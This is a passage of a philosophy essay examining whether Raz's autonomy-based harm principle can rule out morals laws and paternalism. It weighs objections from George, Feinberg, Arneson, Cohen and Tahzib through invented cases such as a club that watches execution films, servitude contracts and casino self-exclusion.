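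Gerald Dworkin objects that punishing someone for immoral conduct may show disrespect for the conduct but not for the person. This is often right. A magistrate can fine her brother for speeding without thinking less of him. But it is harder to separate people from their conduct when the conduct is a large part of their lives. In the 1950s, sex between men was a crime in England. A man on trial for it would have had good reason to feel insulted even if the judge had told him that the law condemned only what he had done. Dworkin could reply that the man was insulted because the law mistakenly treated his conduct as wrong. That seems to explain much of the insult, but it leaves open whether a law against something truly immoral would be insulting too.

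Stanton-Ife's next question is more damaging. If coercion is disrespectful because it subjects one person to the will of another, why isn't it equally disrespectful to coerce someone who is about to harm people? Police who handcuff a burglar subject him to their will at least as completely as if they had handcuffed a member of the Friday club. If the burglar has no complaint because the police are justified in stopping him, then the justification is what removes the disrespect, and a legal moralist will say that preventing a serious wrong can also be a justification.

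Raz would not help his case by insisting that independence matters more than anything else. Arthur Ripstein, a Kantian philosopher of law, holds that the state should restrict only conduct that wrongfully interferes with other people's sovereignty, and he offers this as an alternative to the harm principle. If coercion is wrong only because it puts people under someone else's control, Ripstein's principle seems to follow more naturally than Raz's, and the argument no longer depends on harm.

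### George's case for allowing morals laws

Robert George, a natural law theorist, agrees with Raz that governments should promote good lives, but he does not think this leads to a harm principle. In *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* he concludes that Raz's perfectionism gives no principled ground for rejecting coercive morals laws. He points out that conservatives who accept perfectionism agree on this with liberals who reject it, such as Wojciech Sadurski, who criticised Raz on similar lines.

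Most of the case for coercing the club's members rests on claims that Raz already accepts. He thinks that governments may act for any valid moral reason, and the club's repugnance is such a reason. A swindler loses no autonomy worth having when the law stops his frauds, and the men likewise lose none if they can no longer laugh at executions. Coercing them has other drawbacks, but these depend on the penalty and the circumstances. They count against some morals laws, perhaps most, but not all.

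George adds that someone who faces a morally significant choice acts autonomously whichever way he chooses, so a man who stays away from the club is just as autonomous as a man who goes. This is plainly true if he stays away because he has come to see that the newsreels are vile, but much less clear if he stays away because he fears arrest, since Raz counts independence from coercion as part of autonomy.

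Unlike Devlin, George does not want to punish people just because most of their neighbours are disgusted. According to a review of his book *Making Men Moral* in the New Oxford Review (1994), he thinks a morals law is legitimate only if the conduct really is immoral, and that even this is not enough. He might well oppose a law against the Friday club because the police would have to spy on people's living rooms to enforce it, but he would count this as a reason of policy. *Legal Moralism in Tension with Justice* quotes him as saying that there is "nothing in principle unjust about the legal enforcement of morals".

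George also argues in the book, according to the website Contemporary Thinkers, that morals laws can help maintain an environment that encourages virtue and discourages some vices. Raz cannot simply dismiss this, because he thinks people's options depend heavily on the institutions around them. If a growing fashion for execution films made decent company harder to find, it would harm people by Raz's definition of harm, and the harm principle would allow the state to act. So he and George disagree only about vices that make people worse without changing anyone's options.

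Raz could answer that coercion protects people's autonomy better than it improves their characters. *Contemporary Liberalism and Autonomy II* (2009), a chapter of *Natural Law Liberalism*, quotes his view that a good life consists in succeeding at valuable activities and relationships "largely chosen by the person involved". A threat can protect a householder from a burglar even if the burglar sees no point in it, because the householder still directs his own life. It can also keep a man out of the Friday club, but it cannot make him choose something better for himself. If he spends his Fridays at a museum only because he fears the police, his evenings are little better by Raz's standard, since he has not chosen the museum for himself.

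This seems to be the best reason for treating harm differently from harmless immorality, and it comes from Raz's own idea of a good life. But it doesn't rule out every morals law. Raz asks only that a good life be largely chosen, and someone who has lost one bad option may choose freely and well among the others. Being forced to leave one vile club would hardly spoil the man's life. He might resent the ban for a month, then take up the cello and be glad ten years later that the club had closed.

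Raz gave a different answer in a later essay, "Liberty and Trust". As *Contemporary Liberalism and Autonomy II* explains, he argued that coercing people for the sake of their morals denies them full citizenship and undermines the trust that citizens need. The earlier examples of the burglar and the club member illustrate this. The law that sends the burglar to prison also protects the burglar's own flat. A law against the club does not protect its members from anything, and they learn from it that officials will use force to correct their judgement about how to live. They could reasonably wonder which of their other habits officials will target next.

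George could reply that the men have an interest in becoming better people, so the law does offer them something. Raz can't easily deny this, since he thinks worthless pursuits add nothing to a person's well-being. Whether a law undermines trust also depends on the society. A single narrow ban that nearly everyone supported, including most of the people it affected, might not undermine trust.

George seems to be right that Raz has not found a principle that excludes every law against harmless immorality, but Raz may not need one. Some utilitarians would treat Mill's principle as fixed for practical reasons, and the legal philosopher Les Green defends absolute rules in a similar way without relying on utilitarianism. Governments have often been confident that something was immoral and turned out to be wrong, as with sex between men, and the people they punished could not get back the years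 they lost. A state that barred itself from passing morals laws would lose a few good laws but avoid a great many bad ones. This is a strong case for the rule, but a legal moralist who was pessimistic enough about governments could accept it too.

### When coercion does not insult

Burra reports Raz as holding that an ideal liberal state, guided by a public morality that commits it to protecting personal autonomy, can coerce people without insulting their autonomy. This gives Raz an answer to the question about the burglar. When such a state arrests him, it subjects him to its will, so he still loses some independence. But it doesn't treat him as someone whose autonomy does not matter, because it arrests him to protect autonomy, which it protects for everyone, including him.

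The commitment has to be public. If what coercion expresses determines whether it insults someone, then good intentions that nobody can see are not enough. Suppose a police chief secretly has a troublesome man's passport cancelled because she believes he will ruin his life abroad. She may care a good deal about his autonomy, but he knows only that someone has stopped him from travelling and won't say why. He can't find out whether that person is protecting him or punishing him.

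The state's commitment to autonomy must also extend to the people it coerces. A state that protected householders well but treated convicted burglars as vermin would insult the burglars, even though it had good reason to lock them up. To avoid this, it would have to care about the life a burglar could lead after his release, and probably about the choices he can still make in his cell. Real states often fall short. Stanton-Ife notes that in many jurisdictions the criminal law affects some races differently from others. Someone whose group is searched by the police far more often than neighbouring groups has reason to doubt that the state is equally committed to his autonomy, whatever its constitution says.

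Raz should apply the condition to each law separately, asking whether the state's reason for that use of coercion is to protect people's autonomy. A law against burglary passes this test, and a law against the Friday club does not. A good overall record would not be enough. A government might run excellent schools, treat its prisoners well, and still fine the club. If its general commitment to autonomy meant that none of its laws could insult anyone, it could pass as many morals laws as it liked, and the condition would not support the harm principle.

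Raz describes an ideal state that no actual state matches. If actual states always insult people to some extent when they coerce them, then preventing harm can at most outweigh the insult, not remove it. George would then ask why preventing a serious wrong could not outweigh it as well. It seems better for Raz to say that the insult is a matter of degree, and that a law is less insulting the more clearly the state makes and enforces it for the sake of everyone's autonomy. On this view, a decent but imperfect state can arrest burglars with little insult, though perhaps still some.

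Citizens who do not share the state's public morality pose another problem. A review of Raz's essays in the London Review of Books points out that his case for toleration rests on value pluralism, the view that many incompatible ways of life are good, and that religious fundamentalists reject this view. Raz would not let a fundamentalist community deny its children the education they would need to leave. Suppose a mother believes that her daughter will lose her soul if she learns to live outside the community, and a court orders her to send the girl to school. The court is protecting the daughter's autonomy, as Raz wants, but the mother believes the state is using force to impose somebody else's idea of a good life on her family.

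Raz can reply that coercion does not become insulting just because the person coerced disagrees with it. Otherwise, a burglar who rejected property rights could claim that the police insulted him by arresting him. The reply is reasonable, and the daughter's interests are probably enough to justify the order. But it means that the condition can require at most that the state's reasons really show concern for the autonomy of the people it coerces. It does not guarantee that everyone will feel respected, or even that everyone could be persuaded to feel that way.

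The reviewer makes a related and perhaps more serious point. He thinks that respecting people's sovereignty over their own choices is different from being concerned for their well-being, and that we owe them this respect for its own sake. Raz values autonomy as part of a good life, but a state might be sincerely concerned for a man's autonomy for this reason and still fail to respect his right to decide. If the reviewer is right, Raz's condition is not enough to prevent insult.

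The difference hardly matters in the burglar's case, because he has no right to decide what happens to other people's property. It matters much more when the state restricts a person's choices for the sake of that person's own autonomy. According to Burra, Raz thinks that many paternalistic measures of this kind are unobjectionable. Raz's condition does not rule out coercing people to protect their own autonomy.

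## Coercing people to protect their own future autonomy

Mill held that a man's own good never justifies compelling him, but he also thought the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery. The principle of freedom, he wrote, cannot require "that he should be free not to be free". Mill reasoned that a man's liberty deserves respect because it lets him direct his own life, and that by selling himself he gives up all later use of it.

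Paul is using his freedom at thirty in a way that will leave him with far fewer options at forty. If Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery also applies to choices like his, someone may be entitled to stop him.

### What Mill refused to enforce

Suppose Daniel signs a contract to obey Mrs Ward for the rest of his life in return for a large payment to his brother. Mill's remark could mean that such a contract is incompatible with freedom, so the state may stop Daniel from making it. It could mean only that nobody has to help Mrs Ward enforce it. Or it could mean that the state should protect Daniel's future self from his present self.

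Mill's claim that people cannot be free to give up their freedom is hard to reconcile with his other views. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, an essay on his rejection of paternalism, points out that people give up some freedom whenever they sign a contract, and may accept a net loss of it for the sake of money or comfort. Mill never proposed to stop them. He even thought the law should leave the Mormon marriages alone because the women had agreed to them. Slavery is very different because the loss of freedom is total and permanent. However, Mill does not explain why people may choose to lose nearly all their freedom but not all of it.

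Refusing to enforce the contract is a much weaker measure than forbidding it. Daniel can obey Mrs Ward until he dies if he wants to, but if he wants to leave after five years, she cannot get the police to bring him back. The Victorian Web essay suggests that Mill could defend the refusal without appealing to paternalism. By the time Mrs Ward goes to court, Daniel no longer consents, so forcing him to serve would harm an unwilling man, which is close to the harm to others that Mill's principle covers. On the essay's view, courts could enforce a milder contract that came up for renewal often and limited what Mrs Ward could demand.

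The refusal still disadvantages Daniel. A servant who can walk out is worth less to Mrs Ward, so his brother will get less money, and Daniel can no longer make a binding promise he may badly want to make. But nobody has forced him to do anything. If the law forbade the arrangement, officers could remove him from her house even while he begged to stay.

Refusing to enforce contracts would not stop Paul, because he can play his game without a court's help. Anyone who uses the slavery case to justify stopping him has to argue that his future self needs protection.

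D. H. Regan, whose argument the essay discusses, tried to extend Mill's own principle to cover harm to one's future self. Suppose a motorcyclist rides without a helmet, loses the use of his legs in a crash, and comes to reject his old attitude to risk. Regan thinks he is then a different person in the relevant respect, so his younger self harmed somebody else. By the same reasoning, Paul at forty might be a different person whom the younger Paul harmed.

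The essay gives two good reasons to reject this. First, the motorcyclist may also have promised to support his mother, and his attitude to that promise hasn't changed. If a change in one attitude is enough to make a new person, then fining the reckless rider also punishes the innocent man who made the promise. Second, a crash that kills the rider leaves no later self to harm. Helmets make some fatal crashes survivable, so on Regan's account they would increase the number of victims, which would count against a helmet law. It seems better to say that Paul at forty will be the same man, with interests that he is neglecting at thirty. But then stopping him for the sake of those interests is paternalism, and has to be defended as such.

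### Choosing now and directing a life

The philosopher Robert Young offered such a defence in *Personal Autonomy* (1986). He distinguished occurrent autonomy, which people exercise in making a particular choice, from dispositional autonomy, which they have when they direct their lives as a whole. A particular choice can damage someone's ability to direct her life, and Young thought that others may sometimes override such a choice to protect that ability.

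Suppose Ruth has an infection that will almost certainly cause severe brain damage unless she has an injection today. She fully understands this, but she hates needles and refuses. Her doctors hold her down for a minute and inject her. They have overridden one choice, and she can keep making her own plans for another fifty years.

This argument appeals to a value that opponents of paternalism already hold. Young (1982), in *Autonomy and Paternalism*, had observed that people who object to interference with informed and voluntary choices usually do so because they care about self-determination. Ruth's doctors can say that they care about it too. With the steps filled in, their reasoning might run as follows:

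1. Others should respect Ruth's choices because her autonomy is valuable.
2. Her autonomy includes directing her life over time as well as making this choice.
3. This choice would destroy her ability to direct her life.
4. Overriding it would cost her much less autonomy than it would save.
5. So respect for her autonomy favours overriding it.

The last step assumes that respecting someone's autonomy means trying to give her as much of it as possible. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus paternalism*, rejected that assumption. He distinguished freedom, the opportunity to act on your desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about your own affairs and take responsibility for the results. On this account, the doctors may have given Ruth more freedom, but they reduced her autonomy by taking the decision away from her.

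Young's argument is easiest to accept for children. *Why children's research assent matters* considers a child who opts out of a study aimed at preserving cognitive function, where refusing might damage the child's later ability to make decisions. On this view, adults may sometimes be justified in overriding the refusal, but the reasons to respect it grow stronger the more competent and informed the child is. Ruth is a competent adult who knows all the relevant facts, so by that standard the reasons to respect her refusal are about as strong as they could be.

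Raz thinks people achieve autonomy through many decisions over a lifetime, which suits Young's argument. The paternalism Raz accepts on page 422 of *The Morality of Freedom* is easiest to defend for things that everyone values only as means. The risk of an electric shock adds nothing to a kettle's value, so a rule that makes kettles safer helps people do what they were already trying to do. In a dangerous sport, though, the risk may be part of what makes the sport worth doing.

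This leaves Paul's case undecided, because he values his game for its own sake and so Raz can't treat a ban on it like a safety rule for kettles. Raz would also need a way to judge how much independence people should lose now for a given gain in options later, and to say who should decide.

Paul's case would also take far more interference than Ruth's. Her doctors need one minute, whereas keeping Paul away from his game would mean supervising him for years, watching his flat and his bank account, and punishing him whenever he went back. That would take away much of the self-directed life it was supposed to protect.

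It is also hard to decide what counts as a threat to autonomy. Some philosophers, including Gerald Dworkin and John Kleinig, oppose paternalism in general but would allow it to protect autonomy. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, argues that this exception is either too wide or too narrow. He imagines a calm, intelligent and well-informed woman who has slightly misjudged the strength of a bridge and is about to fall to her death. If her death counts as a loss of autonomy, the exception lets others stop her. But almost any harm reduces a person's autonomy a little, so the exception could permit most of the paternalism these philosophers oppose. A narrower idea of autonomy avoids this, but then others could not intervene if her small mistake were going to cause her horrific but temporary pain. Raz's definition of harm has the same problem with pain.

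### A drug with a one-in-five risk

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on what someone wants to do about autonomy. Let a year of ordinary adult autonomy count as 1. A recreational drug has a 20% chance of halving a user's autonomy for thirty years, so each user can expect to lose 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 3 autonomy-years. A ban could prevent the whole loss, but it would also reduce autonomy, because people would lose an option, face searches, and live under threat of punishment. Suppose each person who would have taken the drug loses 0.05 a year in this way, or 1.5 autonomy-years over the thirty years. With rougher policing, the loss might be 0.15 a year, or 4.5 in all.

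On a maximising view, the state should bring about as much autonomy as possible over people's lives. A maximiser would support the ban if it reduces autonomy by the smaller amount, since each person then gains 1.5 autonomy-years on balance, and oppose it if it reduces autonomy by the larger amount, since each person then loses 1.5. The verdict changes when the reduction passes 0.1 a year, and nobody could measure a drug law's effect on people's autonomy that precisely.

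It also matters whose autonomy the ban reduces. Suppose only one person in ten would ever take the drug, but the searches affect everyone equally. Then even the milder ban takes 1.5 autonomy-years from each person and prevents an average loss of only 0.3, so someone who wants to maximise autonomy should oppose it.

On an adequacy view, a ban should be judged by who would fall below the level of autonomy that people are due. Suppose that level is 0.6 and a thousand would-be users all start at 1. Without a ban, about two hundred of them will drop to 0.5. With a ban, all thousand will be at 0.95, or at 0.85 if the policing is rough. An adequacy view therefore supports even the roughly policed ban, which a maximiser would reject, because it keeps those two hundred people above the threshold.

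But suppose the thousand people live in a poor town and start at 0.7. The ban that lowers everyone by 0.15 would now bring them all down to 0.55, below the threshold, to save two hundred from falling to 0.35. Someone who holds an adequacy view would have to decide whether a small shortfall for everyone is worse than a large shortfall for a fifth of them. If the threshold were 0.3, nobody would fall below it with or without the ban, and there would be no reason of this kind to ban the drug.

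Raz is closer to an adequacy view than to a maximising one, because he thinks harm to autonomy leaves people with less than they are due. His verdict on the drug would therefore depend on where the threshold lies, a question he found very difficult.

On a sovereignty view, this arithmetic doesn't matter, because the state may not ban the drug for people's own sake if they understand the one-in-five risk and voluntarily accept it.

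### Feinberg and the right to decide

In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) developed the sovereignty view in detail. Personal sovereignty is the right to decide about one's own life, whether or not the decision preserves one's autonomy. Feinberg modelled it on a nation's right to govern its own territory.

Feinberg thought that deciding for ourselves is usually good for us, but that when it isn't, our right to decide takes priority over our good. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, compares this with the other positions Feinberg described: that deciding for ourselves is always good for us, that our good takes priority whenever the two conflict, or that we must weigh the two in each case. Feinberg would not weigh them even when the interference was slight, and Pope quotes him as saying that there is no such thing as a "trivial interference" with sovereignty.

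This gives Feinberg a direct answer to the argument for protecting future autonomy. He counted a person's future options, like his health and wealth, as part of his well-being. So someone who interferes to preserve them still puts the person's good ahead of his right to decide. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg's view gives a person's present self authority over his future self. Young people are free to take up smoking because it suits the image they want, even if they know that older people tend to regret it. Courts similarly don't let a man of fifty cancel a loan just because he now thinks he was a fool to take it out at twenty.

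Feinberg's view is less permissive than this may suggest. He requires a choice to be "voluntary enough", and he raises that standard as the possible harm becomes greater and harder to reverse. Roberts (2018) takes a similar view of competence, on which someone making a riskier decision must show more fully that she can acquire knowledge, reason about means, and form and revise a life plan. A state that followed Feinberg could make would-be users of the drug pass a demanding test before buying it.

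Feinberg might even accept a drug ban. Arneson describes how Feinberg could defend a law requiring walkers to wear bright red in the woods during the hunting season. Some walkers would otherwise not think of the danger, and protecting them could justify the law even though it also restricts the few who would knowingly take the risk. Feinberg could defend the drug ban in the same way if enough drug users misunderstood the odds.

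Arneson is sceptical of this defence. He would still find the law sensible if every walker knew the danger, the reckless ones carried insurance, and the hunters would feel no guilt about an accident. The only reason left for the law would then be that it protects reckless people from themselves. He now thinks paternalism is sometimes justified, and he makes several other objections to Feinberg.

No right is plausibly absolute. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates nearly every important choice both interfere with people for their own good, but the theocracy takes away far more of their control over their lives. Arneson thinks others should interfere if the interference is slight and the person would otherwise suffer terribly. Ruth's injection seems to be such a case.

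Arneson also thinks the comparison with nations works against Feinberg. A nation has the right to base its policies on delusions, and nobody thinks the United States would be entitled to send troops into Mexico to correct the Mexican government's mistakes about economics. If people were sovereign in the same way, others would have to respect even their confused and ill-informed choices. Feinberg does not accept this, so he needs to explain why so much should depend on whether a choice is barely voluntary enough or falls just short.

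Arneson's objection about fairness is harder to assess. Some people are much better than others at making choices, largely through luck in their genes and upbringing. Good choosers gain little from paternalistic laws, while bad choosers, who tend to be worse off already, could gain a lot. Arneson suspects that opposition to paternalism is an ideology of the good choosers. He may be partly right, but if the state banned the drug, the people the police arrested would also be bad choosers, so they would suffer many of the ban's harms as well as getting most of its benefits.

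The hardest case for Feinberg is a young man who wants to end his life over a minor disappointment. Arneson stipulates that he is competent and knows he would get over it. In real life, such a person would hardly ever meet Feinberg's standard of voluntariness, and others could stop him for that reason alone. But if he did meet it, Feinberg's view seems to imply that nobody may force him to stay alive. Arneson thinks this is badly wrong, and he seems right. His explanation is that people are trustees of their lives and have a duty not to waste them. That duty doesn't depend on autonomy, so coercion based on it goes beyond Raz's reasons for coercing people.

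Feinberg later softened his view. According to Pope, he conceded in 1988 that a person's own good is always a relevant reason for prohibition, though rarely if ever strong enough to override that person's autonomy, and that giving it no weight at all was too extreme to be plausible. This leaves a very strong but not absolute right. Such a right could allow others to stop the young man and perhaps to inject Ruth, while still protecting Paul, because he faces a smaller loss and would have to be interfered with much more.

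### Vows, addiction and servitude

In *What the Liberal State Should Tolerate Within Its Borders*, Andrew Jason Cohen thinks a liberal state should let people give up their autonomy completely if they do so autonomously. He takes this to follow from Mill's principle. In his view, a state cannot justify infringing someone's autonomy today on the grounds that they will have more of it tomorrow. He calls it "decidedly illiberal" to force people to be autonomous.

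This looks right for some religious vows. Suppose Teresa, a thirty-five-year-old engineer, joins an enclosed order in which she will own nothing, obey her superior, and rarely leave the grounds. She will make few important decisions after this one. A maximiser would have a reason to stop her from joining, and would have to conclude that she should be stopped unless doing so had serious drawbacks. The maximising view seems seriously defective here, because it treats her vocation as a loss for the state to prevent.

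Philosophers disagree about whether Teresa's life in the order could be autonomous. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, some, such as Marilyn Friedman, think a person can autonomously commit herself to any kind of life, even a slave's, while others, such as Marina Oshana, think she must at least value autonomy. Cohen and Feinberg can let Teresa enter without settling this, because they respect her choice whatever life it leads to. Raz can defend letting her enter on the different grounds that a life of prayer is one of the valuable options a society should offer, and that she keeps an adequate range of options as long as she can leave. Without coercing Teresa, the state could refuse to enforce her vows, stop the order from locking her in, and help her find work if she came out at fifty.

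Addiction gives the state a better reason to interfere, because later choices may be less voluntary than the first. The Victorian Web essay notes that someone may freely decide to try a drug and then lose control over whether to keep taking it. If Mark hates his habit and keeps failing to quit, three weeks of compulsory treatment might restore his ability to run his life. A soft paternalist can support the treatment because Mark's daily choice to use the drug is badly impaired. This case for coercion depends on the treatment working, and it may not work if Mark resents being there.

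But Mark might have decided, when sober and well informed, that he would rather be an addict than give up the drug. Grill points out that opponents of paternalism usually allow restraining people under the influence of drugs unless this conflicts with an earlier voluntary choice. A strict sovereignty view might therefore rule out treating Mark against his will, because he chose addiction in advance. Young's view could allow the treatment, since Mark's ability to direct his life is at stake. This seems the better answer if the treatment is short and likely to work. The case for it would be far weaker if it meant locking him up for years.

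Cohen's most extreme cases involve irreversible servitude. In one, taken from Feinberg, a person agrees to lifelong slavery in return for ten million dollars for his family or a charity. Cohen would insist on a strict test of competence, including a psychological assessment and a full explanation of what the contract would allow. If the person passes, Cohen thinks the law must uphold the contract, because refusing to would mean not taking his consent seriously. Cohen compares this to athletes' consent to being hurt when they play together.

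The comparison with athletes is weak. A boxer can stop the fight, and his consent covers each blow because he is still in the ring. Once Daniel wants to leave Mrs Ward, he no longer consents to anything she does to him, and a court that enforced the agreement would be forcing him to go back. The court has good reason to refuse, even if he passed the test on the day he signed.

In another of Cohen's cases, refusing to enforce the agreement would not protect the person who made it. Suppose Daniel agrees to a complete lobotomy, after which Mrs Ward will control his body through an implanted chip. After the operation, Daniel will no longer exist as a person who could ask to leave, so the state can protect him only by stopping the surgeon. Cohen would allow the operation if Daniel passed the test and had a good enough reason, such as a large payment to his family when he was about to die anyway.

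Terrence McConnell, whom Cohen discusses, thinks the law should not accept consent alone in such cases if outsiders cannot reliably tell who has really consented. Cohen replies that a good test could sometimes remove the doubt. But no test is perfect, and wrongly approving Daniel, which would destroy a man who never truly agreed, is worse than wrongly refusing him and depriving his family of the money. This is a strong reason to forbid the operation, and someone who believes in personal sovereignty can accept it, because the purpose of the ban is to protect people who have not chosen voluntarily. The reason would be much less persuasive if Daniel had only days to live and the panel had no doubt about his consent.

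### Asking to be stopped

People sometimes ask others in advance to stop them from doing something. Suppose Priya gambles more than she wants to. On Monday she signs a form telling the local casino to turn her away for the next year, even if she pleads. On Friday she pleads to be let in, and the doorman refuses.

The doorman is blocking what Priya wants now, but he isn't substituting his own judgement about how she should live for hers. He doesn't need to believe that gambling is bad for her, or work out whether keeping her away will leave her with more autonomy at sixty. Feinberg's view, as Arneson describes it, supports him because it allows people to bind themselves, so that a past voluntary choice can rightfully limit a present one.

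He does need to know whether Priya has given in to a temptation she foresaw or has changed her mind. She might have thought carefully for three months, decided that the ban was a mistake, and come back calmly. A sensible form would let her cancel the ban on a month's notice. The notice period would hold her to her plan on a bad Friday without binding her for a year to a plan she no longer has.

A notice period does not help when people cannot reconsider. A competent woman might leave instructions about how others should treat her if she develops dementia. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* describes her control over her later treatment as autonomy rather than paternalism, but only if she remains the same person after developing dementia. On Regan's view of later selves, she might be deciding how someone else is treated. So anyone who uses later selves to justify stopping the motorcyclist will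 find it harder to explain why others should follow her instructions.

Priya and Daniel both asked other people to enforce an earlier choice against a later one, so Priya's form can't be defended just by saying that she asked to be kept out. The better defence is that she gave up very little. The form covers one building for one year, and the casino makes no money by keeping her out. Daniel gives up everything, permanently, to a woman who profits from holding him to the contract. A court could uphold the form and refuse to enforce the contract even if it was sure that both had chosen freely.

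Paul could bind himself too. Before he starts playing, he could ask his sister to lock away part of his inheritance until he is forty, so that he can afford to retrain. If he later wants the money for the game, she is permitted to refuse. But if she suggests the plan and he turns it down after thinking about it, she is not permitted to withhold the money.

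## Whether the wider definition leaves the harm principle with any limiting force

On Raz's definition, Paul may well be harming himself, so the harm principle does not rule out coercing him. It does not rule out coercing a great many other people either, since almost every choice closes off some options for the chooser or someone else.

Critics make three complaints about the wider definition of harm that are easy to confuse. Suppose a town council wants to close a noisy bar and says that it is only preventing harm. The charge of redundancy is that the decision depends entirely on whether the neighbours are entitled to quiet nights, so calling the noise a harm adds nothing. The charge of inflation is that if lost sleep is a harm, then so is almost anything that makes someone's prospects slightly worse, and the council could close whatever it liked. The charge of stalemate is that closing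 the bar would ruin its owner, so both sides can claim harm and the harm principle can't decide between them.

A principle can be open to one of these charges and not the others. If "harm" were shorthand for a libertarian theory on which people owe each other only non-interference, the harm principle would be redundant, but it would still forbid much of what modern governments do. A stalemate could arise even if only death and injury counted as harm, because people may die whichever policy a government chooses.

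### Tahzib's argument for redundancy

Tahzib's complaint that Raz leaves the harm principle with almost nothing to explain rests on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. On Raz's view, someone harms a person only by failing in a duty to him.
2. So nobody can tell whether an action is harmful without first working out what duties people have.
3. A moral theory about what each person is due has to supply these duties.
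4. Once that theory is in place, it already explains why the state should or should not interfere.
5. So the fact that an action is harmful does nothing to explain this.

Tahzib illustrates the argument with freedom of conscience. Thomas Jefferson wrote that a neighbour who believes in twenty gods "neither picks my pocket nor breaks my leg". Most readers would take this to mean that the state must leave the neighbour alone because his belief harms nobody. But someone who defines harm as Raz does must first give some other reason for leaving the neighbour alone, such as the value of autonomy, and can call the belief harmless only after showing that nobody is due protection from it.

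Tahzib thinks the best way to define harm is to tie it to a moral theory, as Raz does. Feinberg similarly counts a setback to someone's interests as a harm only if it results from wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a professional tennis player who loses a match. The defeat may be a terrible event in her life, but nobody has wronged her, so she has not suffered a harm in Feinberg's sense. A critic can then ask whether the limits on coercion come entirely from the account of wrongdoing, with the idea of harm adding nothing.

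Tahzib recommends that philosophers argue directly about their moral theories instead of presenting them as claims about harm. When a politician calls something harmful, listeners are likely to think he means damage that anyone could see, not the breach of a duty in his own theory of justice, so they may never ask him to defend that theory.

The argument seems right about where duties come from, but step 4 needs more support when the question is whether to use force. Two people could agree about what everyone is due and still disagree about coercion. Robert George could accept all of Raz's account of what people owe one another and still want to fine the six men who meet on Fridays to laugh at executions, because he thinks the state may punish a wrong that deprives nobody of anything. Raz would say it may not. Tahzib could answer that a complete political theory would include an account of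 coercion, and that the harm principle is just a name for one part of it. That is fair, but that part would still rule out fining the six men.

This part corresponds to the negative half of Mill's principle, on which preventing harm to others is the only reason for coercion in a civilised community. All of the principle's limiting force comes from that half, which McLeod (2025) finds implausible.

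Raz would have trouble accepting this claim, even with harm to oneself added, because he thinks governments may act for any valid moral reason. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, describes a more modest claim that suits Raz better. On this version, lawmakers may treat the wrongness of an act as a reason to make it a crime, but criminal law does so much damage that this reason is never enough unless the law would also prevent harm. Raz can accept this without denying that wrongness matters, though he then needs his arguments about what is wrong with coercion to succeed.

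### Seat belts and inquisitions

Tahzib also shows that people with very different aims could easily copy Raz's argument that a government harms people by failing to give them adequate options. He treats the argument as a formula with two blanks, one for the environment the government must create and one for the interest that gives it this duty. The table shows three ways to fill them in.

| | The government must create an environment in which ... | ... because people have an interest in |
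|---|---|---|
| Raz | people have an adequate range of valuable options and can choose among them | living valuable autonomous lives |
| A moderate paternalist | measures such as seat-belt laws protect people from their own occasional weakness of reason and will | health, wealth and other parts of well-being |
| An inquisitor | church courts combat heresy and the worship of false gods | eternal salvation and avoiding damnation |

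The seat-belt version would not trouble Raz much, since he accepts many paternalistic measures. The inquisitor's version, which Tahzib credits to Tom Christiano, is absurd because it lets a man burn heretics and truthfully say that he is following the harm principle.

Tahzib suggests two constraints that would stop an inquisitor from appealing to the harm principle. The first is that people may combine the principle only with moral theories that are at least minimally plausible, and one can deny either that people have an interest in avoiding damnation or that such an interest gives governments a duty to hold inquisitions. The second is fidelity to the motives behind the principle, which no theocrat could claim. Tahzib concludes that anyone who wants to make a theory fit the principle must argue, not just assert, that people have some interest and that the government has a duty to serve it.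 But he admits that the fidelity constraint is very weak.

Minimal plausibility excludes very little. It rules out theories that hardly anyone would defend today, and it would rule them out even without the harm principle. It doesn't rule out the views of Raz's more respectable opponents. George could fill in the blanks by saying that the government must maintain an environment that encourages virtue, because people have an interest in having good characters. Many thoughtful people have believed this, and if it passes the test, George can fine the Friday club in the name of preventing harm.

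Fidelity could exclude much more, but only after someone decides what motivated the principle. If the main motive was Mill's wish to stop society from compelling people for their own good, then the seat-belt law fails the test, and so does much of Raz's own theory. If the motive was to protect people's ability to run their own lives, then Raz passes, seat-belt laws probably pass, and George's morals laws fail. Tahzib leaves room for different interpretations of the motive, so a critic and a defender of Raz would choose different ones and repeat their original disagreement.

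Raz's defender can give the inquisitor a better reply. The formula has blanks only for someone who has not yet chosen a moral theory, and Raz has chosen one. He says that to harm people is to diminish their prospects, and that they are due a chance to live autonomously. An inquisitor who puts salvation in the blank is using a different idea of harm, so he may hold a harm principle of some kind, but not Raz's.

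Saving Raz's principle this way means giving up the hope that people who disagree about morality could all use the same harm principle. Raz acknowledged this, writing that without a moral theory the harm principle is "a formal principle lacking specific concrete content" (*The Morality of Freedom*, p. 414). Feinberg wrote that it is "a mere empty receptacle" until lawmakers supply further criteria.

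Smith (2004), in *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle*, uses a similar image to attack the principle, describing it as an empty vessel into which advocates pour whatever values they favour. His main objection is that they then promote the principle instead of defending those values on their merits, which he thinks gives them an unearned rhetorical advantage. He makes this charge against Mill and Feinberg as well as talk-show hosts, and he wants the principle "retired from duty".

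Smith's charge does less damage to Raz than it might seem, because Raz spends most of a long book defending what he counts as harm. Readers of the book can see that the principle depends on claims about autonomy, and they can reject those claims. But the charge is fair when someone borrows the principle without the theory. Suppose a minister defends a ban by saying that her government coerces people only to prevent harm. If she is using Raz's definition and doesn't say so, her audience will think she has promised something much closer to Mill's principle.

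### Carrot juice, daisies and trespass

Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, raises the worry that the principle will not protect liberty enough if any negative effect on a person counts as harm. He considers a range of definitions of harm and argues that none of them produces a plausible harm principle.

Critics' examples can be rather silly, but they make the point, and Edwards discusses several. Hamish Stewart imagines many citizens so traumatised by the thought of other people drinking carrot juice that they can't pursue projects they value. A ban would help them do so, and this is just the kind of ability that Raz wants to protect. Victor Tadros observes that even a ban on sex would probably prevent some harm, since some sexual relationships turn out badly. Edwards suggests that making it a crime to pick daisies would reduce back injuries and allergic reactions.

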